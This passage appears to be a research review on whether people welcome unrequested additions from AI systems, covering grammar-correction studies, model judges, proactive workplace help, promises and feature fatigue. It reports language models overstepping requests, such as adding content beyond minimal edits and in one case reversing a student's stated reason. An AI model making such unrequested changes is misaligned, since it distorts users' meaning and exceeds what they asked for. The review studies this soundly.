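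An edit that differs from the reference isn't necessarily unneeded. *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (Rozovskaya and Roth, 2026) reports that GPT-4 beats traditional systems in almost every language tested when outputs are scored against the closest valid correction. Kobayashi and colleagues found that ERRANT, a widely used automatic metric, had a correlation of 0.70 with their raters' edit-based ranking of ordinary systems. Adding the fluent human corrections and GPT-3.5's output changed the correlation to −0.50, because ERRANT gave lower scores to the versions that people liked best.

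Some overcorrection changes the writer's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. Asked only for grammar edits, Claude Haiku reversed the student's reason by changing it to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready.

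Even when asked for minimal edits, the models increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged changes to its content. But the essays' emotional language shifted even more when the models had no feedback.

### Model judges of corrections

*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,730 corrections by a fine-tuned GPT-4o with reference corrections that differed from them. Two model judges assessed each pair, and two people settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's correction was preferred in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, and the two were judged equally valid in the rest.

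The model's lead comes entirely from the AI judges. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Who decided | Model's correction better | Reference better | Equally valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AI judges, in agreement | 534 | 342 | 237 |
| People, after the judges disagreed | 82 | 112 | 423 |

The people saw only the contested cases, so we can't conclude from the rows that AI judges and people have different tastes. In the overall result, "preferred" mostly means preferred by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The model had also learned from human corrections, so this comparison isn't between a free rewrite and a minimal edit.

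Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, tested more directly whether model judges favour rewrites too much. In the 12 pairs where at least three of four people agreed on a winner, people chose the rewrite in 10 (83.3%) and a panel of three model judges chose it in 8 (66.7%). The researchers conclude that the judges did not systematically favour rewrites too much. But with so few pairs, the 95% interval for people's preference runs from about 55% to 95%, and the difference between people and judges could easily be chance.

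The same study reports that GPT-4.1 mini's choice of the more faithful correction matched human preferences in only 39.5% of pairs from Kobayashi and colleagues' dataset. The dataset records how people ranked the corrections, not which they considered more faithful, so the low figure may mean that people often preferred a version that kept less of the original, rather than that the model misjudged meaning. When Ryu and colleagues asked people about faithfulness directly, the consensus of the model judges agreed with them in 21 of 25 cases.

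The researchers also trained a reward model with and without rewrites in its preference data. Including rewrites raised the model's agreement with people by about 2 percentage points when comparing a system that rewrites heavily with a traditional one, but lowered it by 2.3 to 3.7 points when comparing two traditional systems. Training a judge to accept larger changes may make it slightly worse at choosing between small ones.

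Zhan, Zhang and colleagues built a model judge that checks each edit separately for grammaticality, faithfulness and fluency, and they report 90% agreement with human annotators.

### How far the parallel with code holds

The fluent rewrite is more like a refactor than an added feature, because it is supposed to keep the meaning and improve the form. In the social media example, it has 11 words to the minimal version's 9, so length is less of a problem than it is for a page-size option, and there is no formatting to sway the rater. But better phrasing is immediately visible, unlike a renamed helper function.

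The minimal and fluent corrections each take only a few seconds to read, and nobody has to maintain them, unlike a large patch. So people's preference for fluent sentences is weak evidence that maintainers would welcome refactors.

The raters in these experiments also judged other people's sentences, so they could only guess what the writer meant. One student wrote that it is sometimes hard to find out whether someone has a genetic disorder. A non-expert's fluent version added the claim that genetic factors may "simply be carried". A rater might think this claim improves the sentence, but the student may not have known it or wanted to say it.

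Whether a request for correction includes making the text more fluent depends on the writer's purpose. Someone applying for a job probably wants to sound natural, while a student practising verb forms may learn more from seeing one corrected word. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), a study of Japanese teenagers' English, describes how AI can help learners phrase things naturally but risks losing their own sentence structure. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not tell their raters the writer's purpose, or that the writer had asked for only the errors to be fixed. The raters were choosing the better sentence, which may not be the better response to a request.

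Asking writers which version they like may not reveal whether they have lost their own voice. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on an AI model to write an essay said the essay was less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written without one. Participants chose how much to use the model, so other differences between the groups may have affected their answers.

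A closer test would start with minimal corrections that two editors agree leave no errors. The fluent version would add only optional changes. A third version, the counterpart to the filler control, would reword as much of the sentence as the fluent version does, but without making it more natural. Learners would say whether they wanted only the errors fixed or a text ready to send, then judge corrections of their own sentences.

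## People who receive more help or more features than they asked for

The raters who compared corrected sentences were reading strangers' writing. People may react differently to extra help they receive themselves, because they have to live with it and may wonder why the helper thought they needed it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied these reactions in experiments on workplace help, promises and consumer electronics. Participants never chose between two finished AI outputs, one with an addition and one without, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference rates.

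### AI help that nobody requested

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In one experiment, 761 people each read one of four short scenarios. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and the worker either asked for help or received an unrequested offer. When ChatGPT offered, a pop-up message began "Hey, let me help you with this" and told the worker to upload the data.

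A preregistered follow-up distinguished offering help from giving it unasked. The 571 participants read about an AI assistant built into PowerPoint that either responded to a request, offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed, or announced that it had already generated ideas and attached a draft presentation.

Participants rated their self-threat, meaning how far the helper made them doubt their competence or fear for their status. They also rated how willing they were to accept the help, and how likely they were to recommend that their company keep using the technology. The table shows the averages:

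| Helper | Situation | Self-threat (1 to 7) | Willingness (1 to 7) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT | Offered | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57.2 |
| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80.5 |
| Colleague | Offered | 2.83 | 5.46 | 72.5 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 |
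| PowerPoint assistant | Already done | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every case, but the effect was much smaller for ChatGPT than for the colleague, Taylor. For ChatGPT it was about a quarter of a standard deviation and explained 0.8% of the variation in self-threat, compared with 6.9% for Taylor. The effect was larger for Taylor mostly because people found requested help less threatening from Taylor than from ChatGPT. Unrequested offers from the two were about equally threatening.

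Participants mostly disagreed that the helper threatened them, even when they hadn't asked for help. Every self-threat average is below 4, the midpoint of the scale. They were also fairly willing to accept help they hadn't requested. ChatGPT's unrequested offer lowered willingness by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the time, a random person who had asked ChatGPT for help would be more willing to accept it than a random person who hadn't asked. Each person saw only one scenario, so the 60% doesn't measure how often people prefer requested help.

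### Offering compared with acting

Harari and Amir thought an offer might be less threatening than finished work because it leaves the user some control. They detected no difference (p = 0.518). If anything, the finished draft did slightly better than the offer on every measure.

The evidence that people disliked the finished draft is rather weak. Compared with requested help, the draft lowered willingness by 0.30 points, and the offer lowered it by 0.50. The draft's recommendation score was only 3 points below that of requested help, with a 95% interval from about 9 points lower to 3 points higher, assuming groups of equal size.

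The comparison between offering and acting is also confounded by how much help each assistant gave. The assistant that acted delivered a whole draft, while the one that offered only proposed to work on some ideas and still needed the user to upload the data. A useful draft could make up for some of the annoyance at not being asked. A fairer test would describe the same draft in both scenarios and have the assistant ask permission in only one.

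Anthropic wants its models to point out bugs they weren't asked to fix, rather than fix them. These results give no sign that people react better to a suggestion than to an action. But the results may not apply to coding assistants, because the PowerPoint assistant interrupted someone who had asked for nothing, while a coding assistant that mentions a second bug is already answering a request.

Harari and Amir argue that self-threat explains why people became less willing to accept help. In the PowerPoint experiment, willingness was 0.47 points lower for each extra point of self-threat. The offer raised self-threat by 0.46 points, which would account for about 0.22 of the 0.50-point fall in willingness. The rest must have another cause, such as the interruption. The 0.22 is also uncertain, because the researchers measured self-threat but did not vary it by itself. Someone who already disliked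 AI might report both more threat and less willingness.

Similarly, a 2024 study by Diebel and colleagues, cited by Harari and Amir, found that proactive AI support can lower people's confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI shows a lot of knowledge.

These results don't apply well to output B in the page-number example. Participants imagined a situation and reported what they would do, without seeing finished work. Adding a page-size option also implies little about the user's ability. Renaming the user's own helper functions might feel more like criticism, so self-threat could make people dislike refactors more than added features. It could also make people and model judges disagree, since a model judge has no job or status to protect. An experimenter could test for self-threat by having developers judge the same refactor in their own code and in a stranger's.

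### Promises kept and exceeded

People might also be indifferent to extra work. In *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014), Gneezy and Epley compared reactions to broken, kept and exceeded promises. In a hypothetical case that Government Executive (2014) describes, a friend promises feedback on a paper and then gives less than promised, what was promised, or exceptionally good comments. People minded the broken promise but were no more positive about the exceptional comments than about the promised feedback. The results were similar when people recalled promises from their own lives.

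Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley works, describes an experiment with a real promise. Sixty students could earn money for each puzzle they solved, up to 40, but didn't have time to solve them all. Each student had a partner who promised to solve 10. The researchers had the partners solve 5, 10 or 15.

Students whose partner solved 15 were no happier than those whose partner solved 10, and they didn't think the partner had worked any harder. But students whose partner solved only 5 rated the partner's effort lower.

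Sixty students in three groups is about 20 per group, if the groups were equal. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a modest benefit from exceeding a promise. The rating scale may also have hidden a benefit. A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* shows happiness on a scale from −5 to 5. A kept promise scored about 4 at the time, which left little room for an exceeded promise to score higher but plenty of room for a broken one to score lower. The broken promise scored about −3. When people thought back later, the exceeded promise scored about 3.5 and the kept one about 3.

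Gneezy and Epley's final experiment suggested that the asymmetry arises because people overvalue kept promises, not because they undervalue exceeded ones. If the same is true of AI outputs, people might give a minimal patch extra credit for doing exactly what the assistant said it would do.

But requests differ from promises. Gneezy told Time that people were happier when someone exceeded their expectations than when someone met them, but that promises work differently because people treat them as social contracts. A user who asks for a page-number fix has an expectation, but the assistant may not have promised anything. If the assistant first replies "I'll change the numbering to start at 1", the user may judge the patch more as they would a promise. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same minimal and feature versions with and without that reply.

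The extra puzzles also gave the students more of what they wanted and required no work from them, whereas somebody has to read and maintain an unrequested feature such as a page-size option. Each student met only one partner, but a judge comparing two patches side by side would find the extra work hard to overlook.

The promise experiments had no known independent replication as of December 2026. It is plausible that extra work earns no credit, but these experiments are weak evidence that this is true of AI outputs.

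### The reasons people give for wanting help

People's answers about whether they want additions may not match their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested this with 50 people who handle email at work. Participants played a project manager at a large technology company. In each of 15 rounds, they saw two requests that had arrived by email or message and chose which one they would rather have AI help them answer.

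The researchers wrote 16 scenarios, one for every combination of four factors: whether the request was urgent, whether the reply took much effort, whether the sender was important, and whether the task was routine. In one urgent, low-effort scenario, a director needs new completion percentages on a slide within an hour. In a non-urgent, high-effort scenario, the chief legal officer wants a detailed transition plan by the end of next month.

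| Factor | Correlation with how strongly people preferred help |
|---|---|
| High effort | 0.597 |
| Important sender | 0.244 |
| Routine task | 0.244 |
| Urgency | About 0 |

Each factor had only two levels, which capped the correlation at about 0.87, so effort mattered a good deal. But when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06.

Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. Participants ranked effort second, at 2.18, almost level with urgency. The correlation for urgency also comes from only 16 scenarios, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. People probably overstated how much urgency mattered to them, but they knew that effort mattered.

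In the study, participants cited urgency in 20.3% of the explanations they gave straight after a choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it in a survey at the end. These percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of explanations and the second is a share of participants. Someone who cited urgency in 3 of 15 explanations and again in the survey would score 20% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

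Lai and colleagues built simple rules to predict people's choices and measure how much accuracy is lost by relying on what people say. A rule based on people's stated rankings was right 57.7% of the time, one that weighted the four factors equally 58.9%, and one based on their actual choices 61.3%. The best rule predicted 27 more of the 750 choices correctly than the worst. Part of that gap arose because the researchers, when turning the rankings into weights, gave urgency 40% and effort 30%, although participants had ranked them almost equally.

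Even so, the study is a reason to be cautious about surveys on scope. Most reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey said that appropriate scope strongly influences them, but people can misjudge what influences them. An experiment avoids this problem by varying the addition and recording what people choose.

Participants in the email study had to accept help with at least one of the two messages, so the study doesn't show how often people want a draft they haven't asked for. They also never saw a draft, and someone might welcome the idea of help with a long transition plan but then reject the plan the AI wrote.

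### Choosing a product before and after using it

People may also fail to predict how they will feel about an addition once they have used it. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) studied this with consumer electronics in an article called *Feature Fatigue*. As AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue*, a summary of the article, explains, it reports three studies:

1. People judged products with different numbers of features. They expected a product with more features to do more but be harder to use, and still tended to choose it. This was true of both experts and novices.
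2. People built their own product by selecting features. They still expected each addition to make it harder to use, even though they had picked the features themselves.
3. People evaluated products with a low, medium or high number of features before and after use. Capability mattered more to them before use, and ease of use mattered more afterwards.

In *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), two of the researchers recall that people in one of the studies were at first more inclined to choose a digital video player with 21 features than one with 7. *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006), from the researchers' university, reports that 66% preferred the model with the most features before use, but 56% preferred a simpler one after using a virtual player.

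That leaves at most 44% who still wanted the model with the most features, a drop of at least 22 percentage points. But with three models to choose from, 44% could still make it the most popular one. The release attributes the two figures to separate studies, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the participants or the procedures. TV Technology's *Feature Creep Impedes Digital Appeal* notes that the participants were students and argues that older and less technical buyers would have even more trouble with complicated products. That is plausible, but the studies didn't test it.

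The change doesn't require people to learn anything new about the product. It can happen if they only change how much weight they give to each side:

**value of a feature = weight on capability × gain in capability − weight on ease × loss of ease**

Suppose a developer thinks that a page-size option adds 2 points of capability and costs 3 points of ease, because there is more code to understand. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 at first sight, the option is worth 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, so the developer chooses the version that has it. After a month of working with the code, the weights might be 0.4 and 0.6. The option is then worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, and the developer wishes it weren't there. (These numbers are made up.)

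People in the feature studies expected the product with more features to be harder to use, and most chose it anyway. This suggests that warning raters about the downsides of an addition might not change their choices much.

### Raters who never use the output

A paid rater who compares two AI outputs for a minute is much like a shopper reading a product's box. CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, a summary of the researchers' advice to companies, warns that people who judge a product without using it look only at its features. If raters judge AI outputs this way, preference data will overstate how much users want additions, and models trained on that data will add things that users later regret. Maintainers should be less prone to this mistake because they deal with the problems that additions cause later.

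The researchers advise letting people try a prototype, but a brief trial may not be enough. *A Tale of Two Judgments*, a mid-2000s working paper by Zhao, Meyer and Han, reports three laboratory experiments with an arcade game that paid players according to how well they moved an icon around the screen. Players learned the game with one set of controls, then could buy a new version that kept those controls and added others.

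On average, players were willing to pay more for the new version than they could reasonably expect to win back through higher scores. Those who upgraded soon stopped using the new controls, and they earned less from the game than people who chose not to upgrade or never had the chance. Players still overvalued the new version when the researchers paid them for accurate valuations, prompted them to predict how much they would use the new controls, or gave them a short trial.

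The arcade game is more like the page-size option than the video players are, because the old controls worked exactly as before and players could ignore the new ones, just as a user can leave the page size at 20. The result also raises a doubt about arena votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* kept votes from people who had tried both websites for one to ten minutes, which may be too short to find out whether they would use an extra feature.

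There are several reasons why feature fatigue might not occur with AI outputs:

- The extra buttons on a video player get in the way of the person who bought it. An option in a program's code may be invisible to the people who use the program and a burden only to those who maintain it.
- A buyer can't remove features from a video player, whereas a developer can ask a coding agent to take out the page-size option.
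- Shoppers hadn't asked for a player with exactly seven features, so the other 14 were not unrequested in the way that the page-size option is.
- Some additions become more valuable with use. A reviewer may see extra tests as clutter until one of them catches a bug.

AcaWiki's *The Social Utility of Feature Creep* summarises four studies by Thompson and Norton (2011) on whether choosing a product with many features can benefit people socially, for example through the impression it makes on others. A developer might similarly accept a more elaborate patch because it will look thorough to colleagues. The developer might still prefer it after long use, because the preference doesn't depend on using the extra features.

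The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), which collected people's ratings of their own chatbot conversations and asked for new ratings later. People rated 71 of the 182 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. They changed their ratings after running code the chatbot had written, cooking its recipes, or checking its answers against other sources. Ratings of trust, accuracy and clarity mostly fell. Ratings of relevance changed most often, with some rising and others falling.

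Relevance is probably the rating most closely related to unrequested additions, since people may decide only later whether an extra was useful. Relevance ratings rose in some conversations and fell in others, which doesn't support the idea that people generally tire of extras. But the study did not record which answers contained additions, and people re-rated only 71 conversations (39%), perhaps the ones they had found most useful or most annoying. Researchers could mark the additions in those conversations and check whether relevance ratings fell more often in the ones that had them.
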